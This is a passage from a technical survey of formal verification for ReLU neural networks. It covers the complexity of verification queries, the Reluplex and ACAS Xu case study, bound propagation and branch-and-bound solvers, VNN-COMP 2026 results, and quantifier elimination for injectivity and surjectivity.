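The extra output also fixes an error in Katz and colleagues' translation from 3SAT. They used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and claimed that for x between 0 and 1, this expression is between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that it is in that range for every x between 0 and 1. At x = ½ the expression is 0, so setting every input to ½ passes this check, and the translation turns every 3SAT formula into a satisfiable query. Katz and colleagues corrected this error in a later journal version, but not the argument for membership in NP.

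### How simple a network can be and still be hard

One hidden layer is enough. For a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange build a network whose single output is

|x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (p₁ + … + pₘ),

where pⱼ = ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is a penalty for clause j, and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each absolute value is at most ½, which it reaches only at 0 and 1, and the penalties are never negative. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The example formula needs eleven neurons, and the query is whether the output can be at least 2. This has the same form as the query about the maximum network: a box of inputs and one threshold.

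The box does not cause the difficulty, even though the solutions in that construction sit at its corners. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows this by starting from a graph whose edges have positive or negative integer weights. It uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the graph's nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and adds up w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j.

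If the inputs are 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. For other inputs, a cutoff moving from the smallest input to the largest splits the nodes at each point into those above it and those below it. The output is the sum of the weights of these splits, each multiplied by the distance over which the split lasts, so a positive output requires a split with positive weight. Multiplying all inputs by a small positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if any input gives a positive output, inputs arbitrarily close to the origin do too. One can shift the network to place the hard instance inside any set of inputs that contains a small ball, with any threshold.

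Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even when the weights and biases take only three values: 0, one positive number and one negative number. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), it is also hard for networks of width 4.

These are worst-case results. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can verify all networks, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

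### What follows for verification

Specifications can combine linear conditions with "and", "or" and "not" in any way without leaving NP, because the certificate can also record which side of each "or" holds. Existential queries about ReLU networks are therefore NP-complete. Their universal counterparts, which claim that every permitted input gives a permitted output, are coNP-complete. When such a claim is false, a counterexample is a short certificate that it is false. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, some true properties have no short proof.

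The problem can be solved in polynomial time when there is no need to consider separate cases for active and inactive neurons. A network without activation functions needs only linear programs, and so does a ReLU network if the permitted inputs are so close together that no neuron switches between active and inactive. If k neurons could be either, at most 2ᵏ linear programs are needed to answer the query, so the running time is polynomial for any fixed limit on k.

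Having few inputs also helps. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches between zero and positive output along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. Froese and colleagues note that, in general, the number of regions for one layer of m neurons with d inputs grows at most like mᵈ, so the hard instances must have many inputs as well as many neurons.

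### Which specifications are linear

Many of the properties that people want to verify fit into this fragment.

| Specification | What a counterexample looks like | Networks in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | A permitted x whose output is below the lower or above the upper limit | One |
| Robustness in a box | An x with every entry within ε of the original, but a different label | One |
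| Fairness | Two applicants who differ only in sensitive features and get different labels | Two copies of one |
| Equivalence | One x on which the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance | Two different ones |

A fairness check, for example, compares two inputs x and x′. The formula includes the network's conditions twice, with the same weights but separate variables, sets xᵢ = xᵢ′ for every feature that may influence the decision, and requires different labels. Equivalence matters when someone wants to replace a large network with a smaller one. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that checking box robustness, output conditions and exact equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* shows that finding a violation is also NP-complete when the two networks only have to agree up to a tolerance or on the top label.

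A second copy of the network only doubles the network's part of the formula, but a careless specification can be far longer than the network. Suppose the output should not depend on the order of m inputs. Comparing all orders takes m! cases, more than three million for ten inputs. It is enough to require that none of the m − 1 swaps of neighbouring inputs ever changes the output, since repeated swaps produce every order.

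VNN-LIB, the usual format for queries, has long covered only part of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes two of its limits. Users had to negate their properties by hand, and a query could refer to only one network. To check fairness or equivalence, they first had to merge the network copies into a single larger network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows several networks, and several applications of the same one, in a single query.

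Some tools accept only an even simpler question, whether a single output can be at least 0. Isac and colleagues show how to build the rest of a linear specification into the network. To require that expressions u and v both be at least 0, the network computes −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v), which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. For a strict condition u > 0, the network takes an extra input ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1, and computes u − ε.

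The printed proof obtains "or" from "not" and "and", which can give the wrong output. For the condition u ≥ 0 or v ≥ 0, the values u = v = −0.1 and ε = 1 produce the output 0.8, although both inequalities are false. One can still prove the theorem by first moving every "not" down to the individual inequalities and then using the maximum network for "or", since the larger of u and v is at least 0 exactly when at least one of them is.

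### Why a Euclidean ball does not fit

A box limits each entry of the input separately. A Euclidean ball limits the straight-line distance from the original, which in two dimensions means

(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² ≤ ε².

This condition squares unknowns, and no linear formula can express it. Even with extra variables and quantifiers, a linear formula can define only a finite union of pieces with flat sides, so it cannot define a disc. Wurm notes that among the p-norm distances, which include the Euclidean one, only the largest absolute change in any entry and the sum of the absolute changes lead to linear constraints.

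If the ball is enclosed in a box, a property that holds on the box also holds on the ball, but a counterexample may lie in a corner outside the ball. In high dimensions the corners are far away. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the smallest box around a ball of radius ε has corners at distance 28ε from the centre. If the box is instead inside the ball, any counterexample in it is genuine, but finding none does not prove the property for the rest of the ball.

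The exact condition on Euclidean distance belongs to polynomial arithmetic, which is decidable but in general harder than linear arithmetic. Wurm warns that using Euclidean distance presumably makes the problem much more complex, since the proof of membership in NP no longer works. However, a small change makes the proof work for a ball around one fixed image and linear conditions on the outputs. After guessing the neurons' cases, one finds the point closest to the image that satisfies the linear conditions and compares its distance with ε. Finding that point is a convex quadratic program, which polynomial-time algorithms can also solve.

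## How solvers decide ReLU queries: the ACAS Xu networks

A query about a network with 300 ReLU neurons splits into at most 2³⁰⁰ (about 2·10⁹⁰) linear programs. No computer could solve them all, yet verifiers now answer queries about some networks of this size within seconds. The usual examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### The networks and their properties

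ACAS Xu tells an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 small networks does the same job in less than 3 MB. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of these networks.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values) determine which network to use. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and it gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose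 the highest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict". The query restricts the inputs to a box, with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and so on. With y₁ as the score for "clear of conflict", it then asks for

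y₁ ≤ y₂ ∧ y₁ ≤ y₃ ∧ y₁ ≤ y₄ ∧ y₁ ≤ y₅.

Property 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. An input is a counterexample if any of the other four scores is at least as low as the score for "strong right", so the query joins four comparisons with "or", and a solver can treat it as four separate queries.

### Propositional search with a simplex procedure

General-purpose SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers divide such a query between two procedures. The first treats each linear inequality as a Boolean variable and searches for truth values that satisfy the query's "and"s, "or"s and "not"s. The second checks whether the inequalities selected by those truth values have a common solution. If they do not, the solver adds a clause that rules out the combination and continues searching. There are finitely many combinations and each failure excludes at least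 one, so the solver always halts.

The second procedure is usually a form of the simplex method. It turns each inequality into an equation for a new variable and a bound on that variable, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 becomes s = x₁ + x₂ with s ≥ 3. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies all the equations but may violate some bounds. Here s is too small, so the procedure looks for a variable on the right-hand side that can grow without leaving its own bounds. A pivot then solves the equation for that variable and substitutes the result into the other equations, after which the procedure can set s to 3.

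If no variable on the right can change in the needed direction without violating its bounds, there is no solution. For example, with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, s cannot exceed 2. Each pivot changes which variables stand alone on the left. There are finitely many such choices, and selection rules such as Bland's prevent the procedure from cycling, so it halts too.

In 2017, this combination was far too slow for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested solvers on two of the networks with eight easy queries about whether some output could reach a given constant. All eight were satisfiable, so a solver only had to find one suitable input. With four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, was given the version with 0–1 variables and solved three queries in about a second each but timed out on the other five. According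 to its logs, it was fast when it did not have to split into cases and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to slow exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLU. A general solver receives an ACAS Xu network as a list of 300 "or" conditions, with nothing to mark them as parts of one function.

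### Reluplex repairs neurons before it splits

Reluplex extends the simplex procedure to ReLU neurons. Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds, and Reluplex also lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input. It first corrects variables that are out of bounds and then neurons whose outputs are wrong for their inputs.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two neurons, where z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

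1. All variables start at 0. That is too small for y, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 0.5. (Internally, the error in each equation is a variable whose bounds are both 0.)
3. All linear conditions hold, but the first neuron has input 0 and output 0.5. Reluplex repairs it by raising z₁ to 0.5.
4. The equation z₁ = x then requires x = 0.5, and z₂ = −x requires z₂ = −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, as it should be for a negative input, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

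Reluplex found this solution without deciding whether any neuron was active. When repairs to a neuron keep failing, it splits the problem at that neuron's fifth repair into two branches, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0. The neuron is linear in each branch.

Reluplex is sound because every solution of the query remains in at least one of the two branches of a split. It terminates because each simplex phase halts, the number of repairs per neuron is limited, and no branch can contain more than 300 splits. Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed case, simplex alone decides that branch, so the method is complete. This proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers for speed.

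On the ten properties, Reluplex needed between minutes and days.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" for an intruder ahead and approaching | Holds on 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 6: "clear of conflict" for an intruder far enough away | Holds on the one network tested | 50 hours |
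| 7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | Timeout on the one network tested | – |
| 8: with large vertical separation, "weak left" may only continue or end | Violated on the one network tested | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the specification was at fault. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

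For property 1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. The size of the input box matters as much as the size of the network, because a larger box leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive. Around one test point, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, but needed four hours when the changes could be as large as 0.1.

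### Bounds that settle neurons in advance

If a solver can show that a neuron's input is always positive or always negative within the box, it never has to split on that neuron. Reluplex derived bounds on these inputs during its search. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often fixed the sign of every other neuron's input. Later verifiers compute bounds before searching.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to compare the methods by hand:

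h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1.

The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, and the property is that y ≤ 0. The property holds because the maximum of y is −0.5, at (1, 2).

The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's input z₁ lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and the second's, z₂, between −4 and 2, so each neuron may be active or inactive. Since h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 2, y ≤ 1. This bound does not prove the property. Interval propagation treats the neurons as independent, although no input makes h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2 at the same time.

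The triangle relaxation keeps more of the connection. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with these three corners:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle replaces the neuron's "or" with three inequalities joined by "and", so a single linear program can bound the output of the whole network. For the second neuron, the last inequality is h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 4)/3. The maximum of y in the linear program is then 0, which is just enough to prove the property. The linear program reaches this maximum at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 with h₂ = 1, but for those inputs the network has h₂ = 0 and y = −1. A relaxation can therefore prove that a property holds, but a solution of the relaxed problem may not be a real counterexample.

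For large networks, even one linear program per bound is expensive. Linear bound propagation avoids it by replacing each neuron with a single linear expression. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, so in the example

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/3 − α(1 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂).

Computing the largest value of the right-hand side over the box takes only a few additions. It is 1 when α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound, and 1/6 when α = 1. When α = 2/3, the expression simplifies to 2(x₁ − 1)/3, which is at most 0, as good a bound as the linear program gives. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent on a graphics processor (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

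Good bounds also help the solvers that failed in 2017. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines the 0–1 encoding with tight bounds for each neuron. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi one very large constant M for all neurons. An optimizer starts by letting the 0–1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, and with such a large M this permits almost any output.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the property were y ≤ −0.25. It holds, but the triangle relaxation only proves y ≤ 0, so branch and bound splits on a neuron and computes new bounds in both branches.

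If the second neuron is inactive, h₂ = 0 and y is at most −1. If it is active, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ cannot be negative, so z₁ is at least 0.5 and the first neuron must also be active. Then y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. Two branches are enough instead of four because neither requires a split on the first neuron.

The bound in the active branch used the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Plain bound propagation cannot use such conditions because it tracks only the range of each variable. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that add the split conditions to the linear bound, so the verifier does not have to call a linear-programming solver in every branch.

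Whether branch and bound is complete depends on what it splits. Splitting on neurons gives a finite tree, and every neuron is linear at each leaf. If the verifier solves the linear program at each leaf exactly, it always reaches an answer. Bounds without splitting are sound when they prove a property, but they may fail to decide the query.

Splitting the input box instead works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, but it may not terminate. Suppose the query is whether the network −ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(⅓ − x) can output 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. It can, but only at x = ⅓. A verifier that keeps halving the interval and testing the endpoints never tests ⅓, and the piece that contains ⅓ always has the upper bound 0. The verifier can therefore neither find the solution nor rule it out, whereas solving one linear program would end the search.

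### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

Plain branch and bound handles each branch separately and may run into the same contradiction many times. Suppose a branch with twenty splits fails, but the contradiction depends only on neuron 5 being active and neuron 9 being inactive. An SMT solver would add the clause "neuron 5 is inactive or neuron 9 is active" and never try that combination again, whether the other eighteen neurons are active or inactive.

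Reluplex used part of this idea. If it had made eight nested splits and the contradiction came from the fifth, it could undo the last three at once. Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex still lost much of what makes SMT solvers fast, because it moved the case splits from the propositional search into the arithmetic procedure. Their verifier NeuralSAT returns them to the propositional search, using one Boolean variable per neuron. Its arithmetic procedure combines bound propagation with linear programming.

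To prove y ≤ 0 for the example network, NeuralSAT first computes the bound y ≤ 1, then tries making the second neuron inactive. This gives y ≤ −1, which rules out a counterexample in that case, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "the second neuron is active". This clause implies that the first neuron is active too. The linear-programming solver finds no counterexample with both neurons active, and NeuralSAT has no decision left to undo, so the property holds. On harder problems, NeuralSAT also restarts sometimes, discarding its current splits but keeping the learned clauses, which can lead to a better order of splits.

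Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. NeuralSAT also clearly outperformed Marabou, Reluplex's successor, which does not learn clauses. The first result is better evidence for clause learning because NeuralSAT and Marabou also differ in other ways. α,β-CROWN now has a related technique that infers extra linear constraints, called cutting planes, from branches it has already closed.

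### Results in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 94% of the queries, followed by Vibecheck with 92%, PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation and branch and bound, and had no wrong verdicts. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

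The following results from Ladner and colleagues are for benchmarks of very different sizes. Where the time limit varied between queries, the table gives the average limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% | 79% | 69% |
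| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 89% | 89% | 68% |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | Not stated | 60 | 6 minutes | 63% | 55% | 33% |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% | 89% | 83% |

α,β-CROWN did best on the smallest and the largest networks in the table. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries change a single pixel, which leaves most neurons settled, so the number of parameters says little about how hard a query is.

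The percentages also depend on how the organizers and benchmark authors chose the queries. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes queries that simple bound propagation could prove. For the networks trained to be verifiable, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and about 5% timed out. Kaulen then chose 18 of the benchmark's 60 queries from those that timed out. SuperSimple, a baseline that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved 46% of all queries in the main track and about half of those for ACAS Xu.

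α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, proving 139 properties and finding 47 counterexamples. These include property 7, which had defeated Reluplex. PyRAT's first 45 listed run times, which judging by their order belong to property 1, range from 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours on the networks where it finished. Part of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use.

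### Wrong verdicts

In the competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers. Agate had 955, because of a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs.

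False proofs are harder to catch. If one tool claims that a property holds and another produces a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof counts as correct. ACT received full marks on a benchmark of vision transformers, where it claimed to have proved all 200 properties and the next best tool proved 123. Most queries with counterexamples had already been removed from that benchmark, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu.

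Two benchmarks address this by using queries with known answers. SAT ReLU consists of random 3SAT formulas translated into networks, much as in the proof that these queries are NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100, and SuperSimple got 14 wrong. α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. For a ReLU network, the contradictory sums of inequalities described earlier, one for each branch, would be enough to prove this.

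### A timeout does not mean a query is undecidable

All the ACAS Xu queries belong to a decidable class, and with exact arithmetic Reluplex would eventually have answered every one. A timeout means only that the solver did not finish within the time limit. With better algorithms and faster hardware, solvers can answer queries that once timed out, as they did for the four networks on which Reluplex did not settle property 1. In an undecidable class, no single algorithm can answer every query, however much time or hardware it has.

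A question about a whole flight could be undecidable. The ten properties concern a single pass through a network, but the system keeps issuing advisories as the aircraft move, and each advisory influences the next. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that it is undecidable whether a ReLU network, applied repeatedly with no limit on the number of repetitions, can reach a given set of outputs. The question is decidable for any fixed limit.

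### What faster linear programming would change

In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still listed as an open question whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Such an algorithm would use at most polynomially many arithmetic operations in the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the coefficients have. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms for general linear programs may need more operations when the coefficients have more digits.

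OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm of this kind on November 24, 2026, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimization.

Both results concern a single system of linear inequalities. A ReLU query with k unsettled neurons can still require solving up to 2ᵏ such systems. The queries also remain NP-complete, since the proof relies only on the polynomial-time linear programming that was already known. The number of operations for each system no longer depends on the bit length of the weights, but this makes little difference for trained networks, whose weights usually have a fixed format of 32 bits or fewer.

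The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about the polyhedron that a system of linear inequalities describes. It held that any two corners are joined by a path along the edges whose length is at most polynomial in the numbers of variables and inequalities. Gil Kalai discusses its disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026). The textbook simplex method follows edges to the corner with the best value, so the disproof means that on some polyhedra the method needs more than polynomially many steps from certain starting corners, whichever rule it uses to choose the next edge. The disproof does not directly limit the simplex procedure in SMT solvers and Reluplex, which is not confined to the edges because it passes through points that violate some of the bounds.

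## Specifications that mix "for all" and "there exists"

A network is surjective if it can produce every possible output, and injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Written as formulas, these properties are

∀y ∃x N(x) = y  (surjective)

∀x ∀x′ (N(x) = N(x′) ⇒ x = x′)  (injective)

Injectivity can be stated with only "for all" quantifiers. Its negation is an ordinary existential query about two copies of the network, satisfied when two different inputs give the same output. Stating surjectivity requires a "there exists" inside the scope of a "for all", and its negation, ∃y ∀x N(x) ≠ y, also alternates quantifiers. The maximum network is surjective because the input (y, y) gives y, but it is not injective because (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give 1.

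The order of the quantifiers matters. The formula ∀y ∃x (x > y) is true because x may depend on y, but ∃x ∀y (x > y) is false because no number exceeds all others. Some alternations can be removed by simple rewriting. For example, Bollig expresses that a network ignores the order of its inputs by saying that for every x there is a y that the network returns on every reordering of x. Each input has exactly one output, so the formula can drop y and state that for every x, every reordering of x gives the same output as x.

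Mixed formulas remain decidable for ReLU networks. The linear encoding can replace N(x) = y wherever it occurs, even under several quantifiers, and the result is a formula of linear real arithmetic. The encoding's fresh variables need not add a quantifier alternation, because they can take the same quantifier as x.

### Eliminating one variable at a time

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes "there exists x" from a list of linear inequalities joined by "and". Solving each inequality for x gives either a lower or an upper bound. A suitable x exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, since x can then be the largest lower bound. Take

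∀y ∃x (x ≥ y ∧ x ≥ 2 − y ∧ x ≤ 3).

The lower bounds are y and 2 − y, and the upper bound is 3. Each lower bound must be at most the upper bound, so y ≤ 3 and 2 − y ≤ 3, which leaves ∀y (−1 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 3).

Negating the formula turns the "for all" into a "there exists", which here gives ∃y (y < −1 ∨ y > 3). The two sides of an "or" can be treated separately. The condition y > 3 has a solution because it places no upper bound on y, so the original sentence is false. For example, when y = 4, x would have to be at least 4 and at most 3.

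The same method decides whether a small network is surjective. ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) equals x when x ≥ 0 and 2x when x < 0, so the formula is

∀y ∃x ((x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x) ∨ (x < 0 ∧ y = 2x)).

Substituting x = y in one case and x = y/2 in the other leaves ∀y (y ≥ 0 ∨ y < 0), which is true, so the network is surjective. With a plus sign between the neurons, the formula becomes ∀y (y ≥ 0 ∨ y > 0), which is false because y = −1 satisfies neither condition.

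Eliminating a variable can greatly increase the number of constraints. If half of n inequalities are lower bounds on the variable and half are upper bounds, n²/4 comparisons replace them. Three eliminations can turn 40 inequalities into 400, then 40,000, then 400 million. Most of these are redundant, and linear programming can find and discard them, but this takes time. Alternating quantifiers adds more work, because after each negation one must rewrite an "and" of "or"s as an "or" of "and"s, which can give 2ᵏ cases for k brackets of two options each.

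Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff found a way to avoid this rewriting in 1975. As x increases, the formula can change between true and false only at a bound, so it is enough to test every bound, the midpoint of every pair of bounds, one value below all the bounds, and one value above them. The three bounds in the first example give eight candidates. The formula still grows with each quantifier, but it does not have to be in any special form.

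### Reading real numbers digit by digit

Bollig proves decidability differently, using Büchi automata. Such an automaton accepts an infinite string if it passes through a final state infinitely often while reading it. Here the strings are real numbers written in binary, and both +110.1000… and +110.0111… represent 6.5. The automaton reads several numbers at once by treating them as rows of a table, with their binary points aligned, and reading one column at a time.

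For x + y = z, the automaton checks the addition column by column. It reads from the left, so it guesses whether the next column will produce a carry and then checks the guess. Multiplication by a constant reduces to addition, since 5x is x + 2x + 2x, and x = ⅔y means 3x = 2y. Other automata check equality and ≤.

Each logical operation then corresponds to an operation on automata:

- For "or", one combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either of them accepts.
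- For "not", one builds an automaton that accepts exactly the number rows that the original rejects.
- For "there exists x", one erases the row for x, so that the new automaton guesses its digits.
- "For all" is "not", "there exists" and "not" in succession.

Erasing a row can leave extra leading zeros in the rows that remain. If x = 8 and y = 1, for example, y appears in the table as 0001 to align with 1000. Once the row for x is erased, the automaton might accept 0001 but reject 1, although both represent the same number, so it must be changed to also accept the versions with fewer leading zeros.

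Once all variables are gone, the sentence is true exactly when the remaining automaton accepts at least one input. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the automaton's size by searching for a reachable loop through a final state.

The method also works with a predicate for "integer", since an automaton can check the digits after the point. Therefore, no Büchi automaton can check x·y = z. If one could, the method would decide integer arithmetic with multiplication, which is undecidable.

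Negating a formula can make its automaton exponentially larger, but Bollig cites results showing that repeated alternations do not produce a tower of exponentials in linear real arithmetic. Bernard Boigelot, Sébastien Jodogne and Pierre Wolper showed that a simpler, deterministic kind of automaton is enough, and Felix Klaedtke proved that the size of the smallest such automaton is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

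### The cost of alternation

Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm for linear real arithmetic with unrestricted quantifiers needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas of length n, for a fixed constant c > 0. Unlike lower bounds based on NP-hardness, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Ferrante and Rackoff showed that exponential memory is enough, which gives an algorithm with doubly exponential running time.

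In the hard formulas, the number of quantifier alternations grows with the formula's size. By Sontag's theorem, each fixed number of alternations corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the quantifiers then need to range only over rational numbers with polynomially many digits. Formulas of the form ∀y∃x are complete for the second level, Π₂ᵖ. Refuting one requires a y for which no x works. One can guess a short y, but checking it is a coNP problem. Even a program that answered every existential ReLU query instantly would still have to find such a y.

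### Injectivity and surjectivity of ReLU networks

The complexity of a particular property may be lower than the general bound for ∀∃ formulas. Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete for a single ReLU layer and deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Surjectivity for these networks is therefore no harder to decide than ordinary verification, even though its formula mixes both quantifiers.

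Whether a layer is injective depends on which neurons are active. An active neuron outputs a linear expression in the inputs, and an inactive one outputs 0. A layer with d inputs is injective exactly when the active neurons in every region compute d independent expressions. For one input, the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is injective because one of them is active on each side of zero. Replacing ReLU(−x) with ReLU(2x) makes the layer non-injective, because both neurons then output 0 for every negative x.

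The algorithm of Froese and colleagues searches for a region where the active neurons have too few independent expressions. At each step it finds a set of at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active in such a region, and tries each one. Every choice adds an independent expression, so the search is at most d steps deep and has about (d + 1)ᵈ branches. For d = 5 inputs, that is 7,776 branches, regardless of how many neurons the layer has. Enumerating all regions for 50 neurons and 5 inputs could take about 50⁵, or 312 million, steps.

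Froese and colleagues left it unclear whether deciding injectivity is still in coNP for deeper networks. It is, because the negation of the injectivity formula is an existential linear query at any depth.

For surjectivity with one output, the alternation disappears. Let N₀ be the network with all its biases set to zero. Multiplying the inputs of N₀ by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so a single positive output implies that N₀ can produce every positive number, and likewise for negative numbers. Restoring the biases changes the output by at most a fixed amount, and the network is continuous, so it still reaches every value. It is therefore surjective exactly when

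∃v ∃w (N₀(v) > 0 ∧ N₀(w) < 0).

This argument fails with two outputs because N₀ must reach every direction in a plane, not just the two directions on a line. Froese and colleagues suspect that the two-output problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Sontag's theorem already shows that it is in Π₂ᵖ, so only a proof that it is Π₂ᵖ-hard is missing.

The one-output criterion also holds for deeper networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that surjectivity of a one-input network can therefore be decided by checking whether N₀(1) and N₀(−1) have opposite signs. With two inputs and no limit on depth, deciding surjectivity is NP-hard. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, enumerating all linear regions takes about nʰᵈ steps, and they prove that this is essentially optimal if 3SAT has no subexponential algorithm.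 They also show that there is probably no similarly fast algorithm for injectivity in networks with two or more hidden layers as there is for those with one.

Some architectures are surjective whatever their weights. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) considers blocks that compute x + f(LN(x)), where f is continuous and LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its entries stay bounded. The block therefore moves each input by at most a fixed distance. In one dimension, its output goes to infinity in both directions and passes through every value in between. A topological argument extends this to more dimensions, so proving surjectivity doesn't require a solver.

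### Networks as databases

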